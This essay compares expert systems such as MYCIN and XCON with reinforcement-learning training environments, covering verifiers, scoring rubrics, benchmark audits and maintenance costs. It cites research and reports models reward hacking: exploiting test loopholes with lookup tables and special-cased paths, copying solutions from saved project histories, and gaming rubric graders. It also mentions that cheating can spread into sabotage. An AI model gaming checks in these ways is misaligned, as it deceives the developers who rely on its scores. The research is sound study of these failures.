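Expert systems were hard to build because specialists often couldn't explain the methods they used. Builders of training environments need only a way to test the result, because the model finds a method by trial and error. In *Verifiability*, Karpathy makes the same distinction for software in general, arguing that hand-written programs automate what people can specify, while trained ones automate what people can verify. If checking a result takes much less expertise than explaining how to reach it, most of the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck should disappear.

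Some tasks are much easier to check than to do. The AI researcher Jason Wei calls this asymmetry of verification in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*. A sudoku takes a long time to solve, but checking a finished grid is trivial. Preparation can widen the gap, since anyone with the answer key can mark a competition maths problem. But checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and a diet that takes a minute to invent would take years to test.

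Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. A task is easiest to verify when people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, and the score tracks quality closely and can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them. His evidence is that AI has so far solved most of the benchmarks (standard tests for comparing AI systems) that researchers have proposed. But he notes that a benchmark is less likely to become popular if its answers are hard to check, so this success is weak evidence about tasks that are hard to verify.

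### A bug fix, an expense report and a strategy memo

Pylint, a tool for Python programmers, can draw diagrams of a program's structure. A user reported that the diagrams ignored type hints, the notes that state what kind of data a variable holds. Someone writing rules for the repair would have to explain how to find the responsible code, what to change and how to avoid breaking anything else, and would need different rules for the next bug. A verifier can just run the tool on a small program with type hints and check that the types appear in the diagram, so whoever writes the verifier doesn't need to know how to fix the bug. A scoring guide might add points for readable code, but training can start without one.

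With an expense report, the advantage is smaller. Suppose an employee returns from a trip with a hotel bill, a taxi receipt and a receipt for dinner with a client. The rules for filing these are fairly easy to write, and many companies already have them, such as *if* a client was at the meal, *then* file it under entertainment. To build a verifier, someone works out the correct report for this trip and writes a program that compares the model's entries with it. That is less work than writing out the whole policy, mainly because it covers only one trip. A verifier that could check any trip would have to contain the policy, which would make it a rule base too. The environment builder therefore saves work only if the model can learn from a limited number of trips how to handle the others.

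The builder also has to think of what the model should leave alone. A program that compares amounts may not detect that the model filed the report twice or changed a colleague's report. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) tested the verifiers in two collections of office-style tasks by deliberately making unwanted changes, and found that some AppWorld verifiers accepted duplicate entries.

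Now suppose the task is a memo advising a furniture maker on whether to open shops in Brazil. Nobody could write adequate rules for this, but a verifier is no easier to build. The advice might take years to prove right or wrong, and the company can't go back and try the other option. That leaves a scoring guide. A consultant might write one with four criteria:

- The memo names the three largest competitors (+3).
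- It estimates the cost of the first ten shops (+4).
- It recommends a course of action (+2).
- It contains a figure without a source (−1).

A second model decides which statements are true of the memo. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) adds up the weights of the good features a memo has and the bad features it avoids, then divides by the sum of all the weights, ignoring minus signs. A memo with all three good features and an invented figure scores (3 + 4 + 2 + 0)/10 = 0.9. One that invents nothing but leaves out the competitors scores (0 + 4 + 2 + 1)/10 = 0.7. Training would therefore favour the memo with the invented figure.

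To prevent this, the consultant has to decide how serious an invented figure is and think of other ways a memo can go wrong. A knowledge engineer would have asked much the same questions, so the consultant again has to state expertise that is hard to put into words, this time as criteria and weights. The job is still easier than that of MYCIN's physicians, because the guide doesn't need to explain how to research or write a memo, and the consultant can improve the guide by reading bad memos and noting what is wrong with them.

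Consultants may also disagree about what belongs in the guide, as physicians did about rules. Alperen Keles, whose blog Wei recommends, doubts that two people would write exactly the same tests for the same system, even in ordinary software. Collecting many opinions takes a lot of expert labour. According to *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Dylan Patel and AJ, 2025), OpenAI recruited more than 260 physicians to write scoring guides for HealthBench, its benchmark of medical conversations.

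### How often are the checks wrong?

The pylint bug is one of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark. Its actual tests are worse than the simple check described above, because they require a function called `get_annotation`. The original programmer happened to choose that name, and the task description doesn't include it, so a correct fix that uses another name fails.

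OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4%. In 35.5% the tests required a particular way of writing the fix, and in 18.8% they checked for things the description didn't mention. OpenAI picked problems that models tended to fail, so the rate across the whole benchmark is probably lower. But the roughly 82 flawed problems make up 16% of the benchmark, even if the 362 that weren't audited have no flaws. Three engineers had independently reviewed every problem before OpenAI released the benchmark.

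OpenAI then recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that one too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents and a researcher counted 200 of the 731 tasks as broken (27.4%), while engineers reviewing the tasks separately counted 249 (34.1%). OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%. A model that solved every sound task and no broken ones would therefore score about 70%. The best-scoring model had already reached 80.3%, so it must have passed about a third of the broken tasks, or more if it failed any sound ones.

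Some of the tests were so lenient that a model could pass with an incomplete fix. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' saved histories.

OpenAI traces many of the faults to old pull requests. Developers wrote the tests in them to check one particular change, not to judge every possible solution. The 21,336 training tasks in SWE-rebench also come from pull requests, so they may well have similar faults.

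Mathematics should be easier to check, because the verifier only compares an answer with a key. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) describes a benchmark of very hard problems that mathematicians wrote and reviewed. Second reviews of a random sample found errors in about 1 problem in 20. But *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports an update that addressed errors in 42% of problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. Models' scores rose across the board, although *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) says their ranking stayed similar.

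All three are benchmarks, which developers use mainly to measure models, and no comparable public audit exists for the tasks that laboratories buy. Purchased tasks could be more reliable, because professionals write many of them specifically for training, and a buyer can have another person solve a task without seeing the answer. Laboratories also avoid tasks that the model never passes, which should remove many tasks with tests that reject correct work.

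They could also be worse, because vendors produce them in bulk and outsiders can rarely inspect them. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees complained that everyone uses AI to throw together buggy copies of websites, which are useless for training. Dropping tasks with a pass rate of zero doesn't remove tasks whose tests accept wrong work, since those tasks look solvable.

The best evidence comes from training sets that researchers have published. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) examined 873 attempts from a set that other researchers had used to train a coding model. Each attempt had passed its tests with code different from the reference fix. When Rajan ran the two versions side by side, they gave different answers to an input that the task described in 19.4% of cases. Many of the differences were harmless, but a model reviewing them judged 6.9%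 of the 873 attempts to be wrong fixes. Two further model reviews put the share between 6.4% and 10.5%, and no person checked the labels. In another published training set the rate was 5.4%. These figures look better than those from the benchmark audits, but they measure wrong work that passed, whereas OpenAI's first audit mostly found tests that rejected correct work.

### What happens when a model can exploit the errors

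A mistake in MYCIN's rule base had no effect until a case triggered it, and the program did not search for mistakes to exploit. In reinforcement learning, a model makes a huge number of attempts, and training strengthens whatever scores well, so reward hacking is a problem that rule writers didn't face. Suppose that a model makes 64 attempts at a hard task. None does the work, but one finds a loophole and scores 1. The average is 1/64, or about 0.016, so GRPO gives that attempt +0.984 and each of the others −0.016. The model becomes more likely to use the loophole next time and learns nothing from the other attempts about how to do the task.

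Patel and AJ give an older example from robotics. Researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one, and rewarded it according to the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm turned the red block upside down instead. Patel and AJ say designers often notice such a gap between the reward and the goal only after a model has exploited it. Rajan found wrong fixes in the training data, including one that recognised the random numbers used in the tests and returned answers from a table, and another that made an exception for the exact path a test checked.

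Random errors in a verifier are less harmful than loopholes, which work every time. If a verifier passes 90% of correct attempts and 20% of wrong ones, correct work still earns a higher reward on average, so training still pushes the model in the right direction. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* cites a study in which making half the training verifiers too lenient cut a model's true ability by 7 points. But Rajan cites an experiment on simple programming problems in which leaky tests made a difference of only 0.2 points, so the damage evidently depends on the setting.

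Stronger models find more loopholes. Rajan asked models to write code for 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that passed the tests but behaved differently from the reference fix. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4% of the tasks and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 on an average of 57.8%. Because the models were told to cheat, these rates don't show how often they would do so in ordinary training, but they do show that a verifier strong enough for one model may not be strong enough for its successor. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026), leading models were also told to cheat, and they succeeded on 22% of 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks. The paper warns that closing one loophole can leave others open.

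A model that can cheat won't necessarily learn to. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that Qwen 3 models learned to cheat very slowly in reinforcement learning, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to look for hacks. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained models on examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on 13 others without asking them to cheat. GPT-OSS 20B used an exploit in about 25% of cases, compared with less than 5% for Qwen 3 32B. These are fairly small, openly available models, so leading models may behave differently.

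Barber and Denain's interviewees say models have become better behaved over the past year, but they still rank resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of a task. One founder says checking for it takes "many many iterations". MYCIN's builders also fixed and tested their program repeatedly, but they were looking for ordinary mistakes in a program that didn't change on its own. An environment builder has to fix the verifier while the model gets better at exploiting it.

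Work on the environments continues after training starts. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories (collections of code) during the run, even though its developers had audited the environments beforehand. Some of the public environments they used gave away answers. SWE-rebench V2, for example, revealed the names of hidden tests in its feedback. *Avalon-M1* also cites MacDiarmid and colleagues' finding that models that learn to cheat in coding environments can go on to misbehave more broadly, for instance by sabotaging work.

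All this checking limits how fast vendors can grow. One founder told Barber and Denain that the only thing limiting the company's revenue was how hard it was to produce more tasks at the required quality. A researcher said it was hard to motivate contractors and to make sure they weren't getting a language model to do the work.

Repairing a task can be cheap, however. By Rajan's account, the maintainers of SWE-bench Pro repaired or retired 480 of its 731 tasks in 404 engineer-hours, or about 50 minutes each. That adds only modestly to the price of most tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports that for 223 of the repaired tasks, the only task-specific change was to the grading files. When Rajan later attacked a sample of 100 tasks from the new version, 23 could still be hacked, so the first round of repairs did not find every flaw.

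### Do scoring guides work as rewards?

A scoring guide can extend training to work that has no exact answer. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) treats a right-or-wrong check as a guide with one criterion, so both fit into the same training procedure. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes a study that used exact checks for problems with definite answers and guides for open questions. The combination worked better than either alone.

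Mahmoud and colleagues tested how well such gains hold up. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to answer medical and scientific questions, and another model graded its answers using a scoring guide for each question. The grader was the weak GPT-4o-mini in some runs and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in others. A panel of three leading models then judged the same answers against the same criteria.

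At regular intervals, the researchers measured what share of the criteria newly credited by the grader all three panel members rejected. With the weak grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The model was increasingly learning to get credit from the grader without meeting the criteria. Two larger versions of the model, trained only on the medical questions with the weak grader, showed the same pattern. A common grading error was to credit a two-part criterion when the answer satisfied only one part. With the stronger grader, the rejected share stayed at 15–21% in medicine and 19–28% in science.

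Even with the stronger grader, the medical training made answers worse in some ways. Judges who used the guides preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, but judges from the same three model families who didn't use the guides preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

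The guides' weighting plausibly explains this. About 90% of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, so a longer answer had more chances to earn points. Less than 9% depended on avoiding errors or other undesirable content. Like the consultant with the Brazil memo, the people who wrote the guides could list what an answer should include much more easily than all the ways it could go wrong.

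The four main runs used the same small model, with one run per setting, and all the judges were models. The result is also less discouraging on HealthBench, where physicians wrote the grading guides. The model trained with the stronger grader kept improving to the end on that benchmark, while the one trained with the weak grader lost a quarter of its gain. But 76% of HealthBench's weight is on things an answer should contain, so its scores may not reflect some of the same faults.

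Researchers are trying to make grading guides harder to exploit. A model might learn to open every answer with a bulleted summary because the guides reward good organisation. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out randomly chosen criteria at each training step, so that no fixed template reliably earns points. This may discourage such habits, but it can't add a criterion the expert forgot.

### Can models write the tasks and verifiers?

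Models could do much of the work of building and checking environments. *Cowork-Gym* (2026) describes a system in which one component builds a simulated workplace and another writes its verifier. A third runs the environment to look for broken interfaces, leaked answers and verifiers that give wrong scores. It sends each fault back to the component responsible, and the system rejects environments that still fail after a set number of repairs. In *WorkFactory* (2026), a model attempts each generated task and reports any faults. Only faults that block the work trigger a repair, so lesser errors can remain in the tasks the system keeps.

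These checks are weaker if the reviewing model shares the writing model's misunderstandings. Rajan had a model write new tests to close loopholes in coding tasks, and the correct solution failed 61.9% of them. A second model judged whether each new test blocked its loophole. Even after Rajan discarded the tests that the correct solution failed, 38% of the second model's positive verdicts that he could check by running the code were wrong.

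Running the code gives a better filter. Rajan kept a repair only if the reference fix passed the new test and the wrong fix failed it. This gave him working tests for 290 of the 324 wrong fixes he had confirmed in one set of training data. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), by the maintainers of the benchmark Terminal-Bench, likewise requires that a known correct solution run reliably. AI agents look for defects and propose repairs, which the maintainers then review. OpenAI expects this kind of audit to get easier as models improve.

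Code suits the method unusually well because a reference solution often exists and a computer can run it. An expense report has something similar if a person has worked out the right entries. For a strategy memo, a model could write the task and a long, sensible-looking scoring guide, and another model could confirm that the guide is clear and consistent. But somebody who can recognise good advice would have to read the memos to find out whether the guide gives the best advice the highest scores.

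## What did it take to keep XCON's rules current, and will environments need the same upkeep?

Rules and verifiers both cost money to maintain. The best-known example from the expert-system era is R1, later renamed XCON, which Digital Equipment Corporation relied on for years to work out how to assemble the computers its customers ordered. By 1987 it had grown to 6,200 rules, and *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway et al., 1987) reports that about half of them changed every year. That is roughly 60 rules a week.

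### How R1 configured an order

Digital let customers choose from about 420 parts for the VAX-11/780, the first computer R1 handled. A typical machine contained around 90 of them, and most orders were one of a kind. About a fifth of the orders lacked something the machine needed. Employees called technical editors worked out how the parts fitted together and drew diagrams for the people who assembled the machines. *The Formative Years* (McDermott, 1981) reports that Digital had tried several times to write an ordinary program to do this work and failed. John McDermott, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, offered to try with rules.

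Unlike MYCIN, which worked backwards from a question, R1 worked forwards from the order. It kept facts about the parts and how much of the machine it had already put together, and each rule it applied updated those facts. An order typically took about 1,000 such steps.

One rule dealt with multiplexers, boards that connect several terminals to the computer. A multiplexer goes into slots in a backplane, a set of connectors inside a cabinet, and also needs space on a panel. The rule applied when R1 was placing boards of this general type, had chosen a multiplexer to place next, and had found a backplane with enough free slots but had not yet assigned panel space. The rule then switched R1 to checking for panel space, which activated another group of rules.

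Often the facts matched several rules at once. If one rule used all the facts that another did and more, the inference engine chose it as the more specific rule. A developer could therefore write a general rule for placing boards and later add an exception for multiplexers without editing the general rule.

### From 250 rules to 6,200

McDermott's first version took about three person-months and could configure simple orders. He guessed that it contained about half the knowledge it needed. Experts at Digital then reviewed its configurations for harder orders. Each mistake they found usually led to several new rules, because discussing it reminded them of related situations. Within five months, rules for special situations had tripled the total number of rules.

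Polit, who worked on AI at Digital, continues the story in *R1 And Beyond*. Middlesex University's teaching page *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* gives some figures for 1986.

| Date | Rules | Other figures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | about 250 | fewer than 100 parts in the database | McDermott |
| September 1979 | about 750 | 420 parts in the database | McDermott |
| June 1980 | about 500, after a rewrite | | McDermott |
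| December 1980 | about 850 | 12 staff in Digital's group | McDermott |
| about 1981 | about 1,000 | Digital takes over maintenance | Polit |
| about 1984 | 2,500 | covers all VAX-11 computers made in the US | Polit |
| 1986 | | 80,000 orders so far; savings of $25 million a year | Middlesex University |
| 1987 | 6,200 | about 50% of rules change each year | Soloway and colleagues |

### Where the work came from

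Some of the work consisted of correcting errors. In the autumn of 1979 Digital tested R1 on its 50 most recent orders. Six experts checked the results and found 12 mistakes, all of them easy to fix. The company began using R1 in January 1980 and expected it soon to get at least 90% of orders right. But between May and December the factories filed problem reports on about 40% of orders. The causes fell fairly evenly into five groups:

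- a wrong description of a part in the database
- a wrong rule
- a missing rule
- an error in the order data that R1 received
- a misunderstanding by the person who filed the report.

Each cause therefore accounted for reports on about 8% of orders, and faults in R1's own rules and part descriptions accounted for about 24%. R1 had made mistakes at the same rate in the test, 12 in 50, and engineers had corrected all of those. McDermott explains that R1 had still processed only a tiny fraction of the possible orders. The average order had also become more complicated. Somebody also had to investigate the reports that turned out to be misunderstandings.

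R1's rule base grew by about 350 rules in the second half of 1980, but only about 100 of them supplied knowledge that problem reports had shown to be missing. The other 250 or so gave R1 abilities that its users had asked for or that Digital wanted for its sales offices. About 50 of these dealt with incomplete orders. R1's developers had designed it to add any missing parts, but a factory would assemble what it could and ask the customer about the rest, so it couldn't build from R1's diagrams. The new rules made R1 configure such orders a second time, leaving out whatever depended on the missing parts. Another 100 rules let R1 follow special instructions from customers who bought many nearly identical machines, and another 100 let it plan where the cabinets would stand in a room so that it could work out the cable lengths.

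New products added to the work because each part needed eight to ten facts in R1's database. Collecting these facts for the original 420 parts took about three person-months because no single source at Digital had them all. A new computer could also need new rules. In October 1980, two members of Digital's group extended R1 to the VAX-11/750. Polit says maintainers continually modified the program to accommodate new options.

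McDermott thinks the project would probably have failed if he had started with Digital's older PDP-11 computers, as he nearly did. They had more than ten times as many parts, and the constraints on combining them were less specific.

Interactions between rules caused further trouble. By early 1980 the program contained duplicates and clusters of narrow rules where one general rule would do. McDermott and three colleagues rewrote it in about four person-months, longer than the first version had taken. The new program did slightly more with 500 rules than the old one had with 750. McDermott thought adding knowledge piece by piece was unavoidable but tended to leave a convoluted rule base, and he expected the program to need at least one more rewrite.

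In 1981 he could still report that major additions had left the existing rules almost untouched. By 1987, Soloway and colleagues report, XCON performed satisfactorily but was getting harder and harder to change. The system of exceptions may help explain this. Because a more specific rule took precedence, a maintainer couldn't tell from a general rule alone when it would apply. A new rule that put a board in a different slot also changed the cabinet layout that later rules worked from. Another difficulty, according to Yen, Juang and MacGregor in *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability*, is that developers of large rule-based systems usually don't specify clearly what each rule is for.

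A program with 850 rules contains about 361,000 pairs of rules. One with 6,200 rules contains about 19.2 million, 53 times as many. In most pairs, the two rules don't affect each other, but a maintainer has to know in which pairs they do. Digital's developers responded by dividing the rules into modules, so that each maintainer could specialise in part of the product range. They also created a new rule language, RIME, and began writing XCON's successor in it.

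Splitting the 6,200 rules into 62 modules of 100 rules each would have left only about 307,000 pairs of rules sharing a module, fewer than the total number of pairs in the 850-rule program. The modules couldn't have been completely separate, though, because a part placed by one module takes up room that another module's parts may need.

### Did the upkeep pay for itself?

Polit thinks maintenance is probably the largest cost of an expert system. Of the 12 people in Digital's first XCON group, five maintained the rules, three collected data about parts, three worked on getting information to and from the departments that used the system, and one managed the group. Most had no background in AI, and they needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon to take over the program. When Digital adopted a second system, XSEL, which helped salespeople choose parts, the XCON maintainers had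 no time to maintain it too. The company then set up a training programme with a 14-week course and a nine-month apprenticeship.

The claimed savings could have paid for a great deal of upkeep. Middlesex University gives about $25 million a year, and a University of Auckland course text says Digital put the figure at around $40 million, against a cost of "many millions of dollars". Both figures are second-hand, and Digital was proud of its program and had reason to estimate generously. But even if the group had grown tenfold, to 120 people costing $100,000 each, its payroll would have been $12 million a year, about half the lower figure.

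XCON is therefore a precedent for high upkeep, not just for failure. Upkeep can be worth its cost when the same job comes up tens of thousands of times and mistakes are expensive. The Auckland text describes computer installations, though not Digital's, that ran weeks late because nobody had ordered certain cables. Digital went on to build more such programs. *Expert systems for configuration at Digital* (1989) describes what members of Digital's team had learned from a decade of designing and building them.

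### Which parts of an environment go out of date?

Out-of-date software in a training environment does less harm than an out-of-date rule did in XCON. XCON used its rules on every order, so if nobody had entered a new part, the next customer who ordered it could get a faulty configuration. A language model uses an environment only during training. It can still learn to search for messages in an old copy of Slack, even if the buttons have moved in the current version, as long as it can cope with small differences in layout.

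Replacing old copies also looks affordable. If a laboratory owned 500 copies of websites at $20,000 each and 50 copies of complicated products at $300,000 each, the whole collection would cost $25 million. Replacing half of it every year, the same share as XCON's rules, would cost $12.5 million a year, just over 1% of the $1 billion that Anthropic reportedly discussed spending on environments.

Software companies could help keep the copies accurate. Barber and Denain note that a company like Salesforce understands its own product better than anyone, and they think firms that partner with AI laboratories are probably often helping to build environments or tasks. Other companies are hostile to AI agents. Amazon, for example, has blocked most agents from its site and sued the AI company Perplexity over a shopping tool.

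An out-of-date answer is worse than an out-of-date button in the interface, because training reinforces the mistake. For example, a verifier for tax returns that still uses last year's rates will reward the wrong figure. In some tasks, the builder can prevent this by stating the year in the prompt and supplying that year's rates. This is harder when the task depends on professional practice, which changes without an announced date.

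Buyers' demands change too, as Digital's did, so a vendor can be left with thousands of tasks that still work but that nobody wants. One founder told Barber and Denain that coding environments used to require little more than a fix that passed certain tests. Newer ones are meant to reproduce how a programmer works, with a code editor, a project on GitHub and a program for tracking jobs. Another interviewee thought demand for maths tasks might be shrinking.

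### What happens when a model outgrows its tasks?

XCON's rule about multiplexers remained useful as long as Digital sold multiplexers, however good the rest of the program became. But a training task loses value as the model improves, even if the software and the right answer stay the same. This is why one of Barber and Denain's interviewees would consider dropping a task once the model passes it around 70% of the time.

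A task at that level can still teach the model something. With scores of 1 and 0 and a pass rate of *p*, the average squared difference between an attempt's score and the group's average is

p(1 − p)

which comes to 0.21 at a pass rate of 70%, exactly the same as at 30%. At 95% it falls to about 0.05. A laboratory that drops tasks at 70% is therefore probably doing so because it has harder ones with more left to teach. If it ran short of those, it could keep the old ones for longer, at the price of slower learning.

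A lab can also buy tasks before its model can solve them. One interviewee suggested a mixture of tasks that the model initially solves 0%, 5% and 30% of the time. The model may learn to solve the first group later in the training run.

Suppose a laboratory keeps 100,000 tasks in use and replaces half of them every year, at $1,000 each, for $50 million a year. As models improve, the replacements have to be harder. If complexity must double every six to eight months, as the head of Halluminate estimates, and cost rises in proportion, each task would cost about three to four times as much after a year. Replacing the same number would then cost roughly $140 million to $200 million. This probably overstates the increase, because a task that is twice as complex needn't cost twice as much and AI tools can do part of the work. Even so, it suggests that better models could add more to the cost of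 upkeep than changes in the software they are trained on.

### Do environments interfere with one another?

Verifiers need repairs, but most repairs affect only one task. A coding task usually has its own saved copy of a software project, so changing its tests can't break other tasks. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro needed about 50 minutes of engineering time for each task they repaired or retired. At that rate, one round of work on 100,000 faulty tasks would take about 42 person-years, and a round on a million would take 420. This labour grows only in proportion to the number of tasks, whereas XCON's maintainers also had to consider how each new rule would affect the existing ones.

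This advantage is smaller where many tasks share an environment. In a copy of Excel, for example, changing how the program stores dates could break every verifier that reads a date. Engineers can find these faults by running a known correct solution to each task after every change, much as MYCIN's builders reran old cases after editing a rule. They have to check every task that uses the same copy, but not the rest of the collection.

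Tasks can also affect each other through the model, since they all train the same weights. Buyers want some of this transfer, and one of Barber and Denain's interviewees said that tasks should resemble each other and draw on common skills, so that practice on one helps with the next. Bad behavior can spread the same way. For example, a model that learns to cheat on coding tasks can go on to misbehave elsewhere.

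Such interference is harder to trace than a conflict between rules. A maintainer at Digital could check whether two rules conflicted by reading them, but a developer who suspects that a group of tasks is causing interference may have to train one model with those tasks and another without them, then compare the results. Mechanize estimates $2,400 in compute per task, which puts a full run on 100,000 tasks at $240 million. A laboratory would therefore normally have to compare smaller runs, and the result might not hold at full scale.

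### Does a skill survive when its environment is retired?

When a maintainer deleted a rule from XCON, the program lost what that rule did. A model that has trained in an environment keeps the skill after the environment is deleted, because the skill is stored in the model's weights, which change only if someone trains the model further.

Further training can make a neural network lose an old skill while it learns new ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A model that reaches 70% on spreadsheet tasks and then trains for weeks on legal documents might fall to 50% on spreadsheets, or it might improve if the legal work uses some of the same skills. The interviewee is willing to drop tasks at 70%, which suggests that he or she doesn't expect the skill to disappear quickly, but this is only indirect evidence.

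A laboratory can measure the loss of skill directly by keeping some retired tasks as a test and running them at intervals while training continues on other work. If the pass rate falls, it can put some of the old tasks back into training. It needs to maintain only the environments in this sample, since a broken verifier there would make a skilled model look as if it had forgotten.

A new model trained from scratch has no spreadsheet skill to retain, so an environment that one model has outgrown may be useful again for its successor. The lab could run the environment again or use recordings of earlier successes. Barber and Denain report that some labs save successful attempts and train models to imitate them, which takes only one good attempt per task. Recordings greatly reduce upkeep because they don't need a working copy of the software or a verifier. But they also preserve the old software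 and the old answers, and a model that only imitates them has no chance to find a better method by trial and error.

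## Do environment-trained models fail at the edges as expert systems did?

Users will bring a program cases that its builders did not prepare for, however carefully the builders keep their cases up to date. Expert systems could fail badly on these, sometimes even when they handled very similar problems as well as a specialist, and critics called them brittle. Language models also have odd weaknesses alongside great strengths. Their performance usually declines more gradually, but it is harder to predict which cases will cause trouble.

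### MYCIN inside and outside its range

MYCIN covered blood infections and meningitis. Its builders formally tested its advice three times. In the first two tests, specialists approved of about 75% of the advice, which seemed low for an expert program. But *The Problem of Evaluation*, another chapter of the MYCIN book, notes that the specialists knew they were judging a computer and may have been stricter as a result. No one knew how often specialists would approve of each other's advice, either.

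The third test, reported in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979), dealt with both problems. A physician who didn't know the program's methods picked ten difficult meningitis cases from hospital records. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The treatment each patient had received made a tenth set of prescriptions. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions in random order, without knowing that a program had written some of them.

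| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" | Cases (of 10) acceptable to most raters | Cases where the treatment missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Research fellow | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Five specialists (average) | 55.5% | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

The best-rated specialist scored 62.5%, two ratings out of 80 behind MYCIN. With ten cases, that supports the claim that MYCIN was as good as the specialists, but not that it was better. In the three cases where MYCIN did not get most raters' approval, it had prescribed penicillin alone, and many raters wanted two drugs.

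MYCIN could also work with incomplete information. In one case, a purplish rash was an important clue to the type of meningitis, but the program would have treated for that type even without the rash, because the patient's age and spinal fluid already pointed to it. So hard cases and missing findings didn't necessarily make it fail, as long as the patient had the kind of illness it was built for.

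In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1984) reports that if a user told MYCIN a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, it would recommend two weeks of the antibiotic tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die long before the course ended. MYCIN had rules about bacteria, symptoms, tests and drugs but no concept of death, so it couldn't take into account that a patient might not live two weeks.

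McCarthy called such programs brittle, meaning they are hard to extend beyond the scope their designers intended and usually don't recognise their own limits. He thought the gap mattered less if the user had common sense, since a doctor would know to treat the diarrhoea as well. The experts he consulted disagreed about whether that was enough. Some would have sold MYCIN to doctors if somebody kept it up to date, while others thought it was nowhere near usable because it didn't recognise its own limits.

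### How a rule base fails

Sometimes an expert system has no rule that matches the case. Doctors came to understand Legionnaires' disease only after MYCIN was finished, so the program contained nothing about the bacteria that cause it. When a user typed in a new organism such as this, the program displayed "unrecognized response". That is unhelpful but fairly safe, because the doctor can see that the program cannot help.

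A rule that matches for the wrong reason is more dangerous. *Interaction with Expert* describes a program that ranked lung cancer first, with a certainty of 0.81, for a 17-year-old girl with a persistent fever and heart symptoms. She had endocarditis, an infection of the heart's lining, but the program gave its wrong answer in the same form as a right one. A physician agreed that her symptoms fitted lung cancer but would never have expected it in someone so young. The builders then added rules about age.

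In *Artificial Intelligence as Common Sense Knowledge*, Lenat jokes that if you asked MYCIN to help with a broken bicycle, it would tell you which kind of meningitis the bicycle most likely had. In his more realistic example, a diagnostic program might have the rule that if the doctor asks whether the patient has a problem and the patient says yes, then the patient has it. This works for headaches but can fail for a family history of insanity, which the patient may lie about. Somebody then adds an exception for things people lie about, and later another for the next surprise. These exceptions, like MYCIN's rule that a male patient isn't pregnant, are common sense rather than medical knowledge.

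Most of these programs had no way to catch such a mistake. Bobrow and colleagues point out that the programs' rules often didn't state the limits of the knowledge they contained. MYCIN had no model of how a disease produces symptoms or how treatment cures it, so it couldn't independently check its conclusions. Research programs such as Sophie, which diagnosed faulty devices by reasoning from physical principles, did have causal models, but were usually too slow for large practical problems.

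Some expert systems handled their limits better. Xerox built one called Pride to help engineers design the part of a copier that moves the paper. Its developers assumed that some design knowledge would always be missing. Pride checked each design against explicit constraints, such as the minimum width of one roller relative to another. If a design broke a constraint and none of the stored advice produced an acceptable change, Pride prompted the engineer for input. This worked because the program could test a design separately from the rules that had produced it, whereas MYCIN had no comparable test for a prescription.

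Lenat wanted to supply the missing common sense with Cyc, whereas John Holland, who had developed learning methods modelled on evolution, wanted programs to improve their own rules. His proposed systems strengthen rules that lead to good results and create new ones by combining or generalising existing rules. General rules can then deal with a case that no specific rule fits. Training environments also strengthen whatever worked, but without any rules.

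### How uneven are current models?

A model has jagged abilities if it is very good at some tasks and weak at others that seem no harder to people. The term comes from a 2023 experiment in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants access to GPT-4. GPT-4 improved their work on a range of tasks. But on another task, which the researchers chose because it was beyond the model's abilities, consultants who used GPT-4 were more likely to get the answer wrong than those who didn't.

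GPT-4 is long out of date, but newer models are uneven too. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. In September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the index with 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. Astra scored a record 170 on maths benchmarks alone, but on software engineering it scored 164, behind Fable 5.1's 167.

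Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains how to read these numbers. The index predicts a model's score on a benchmark as

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

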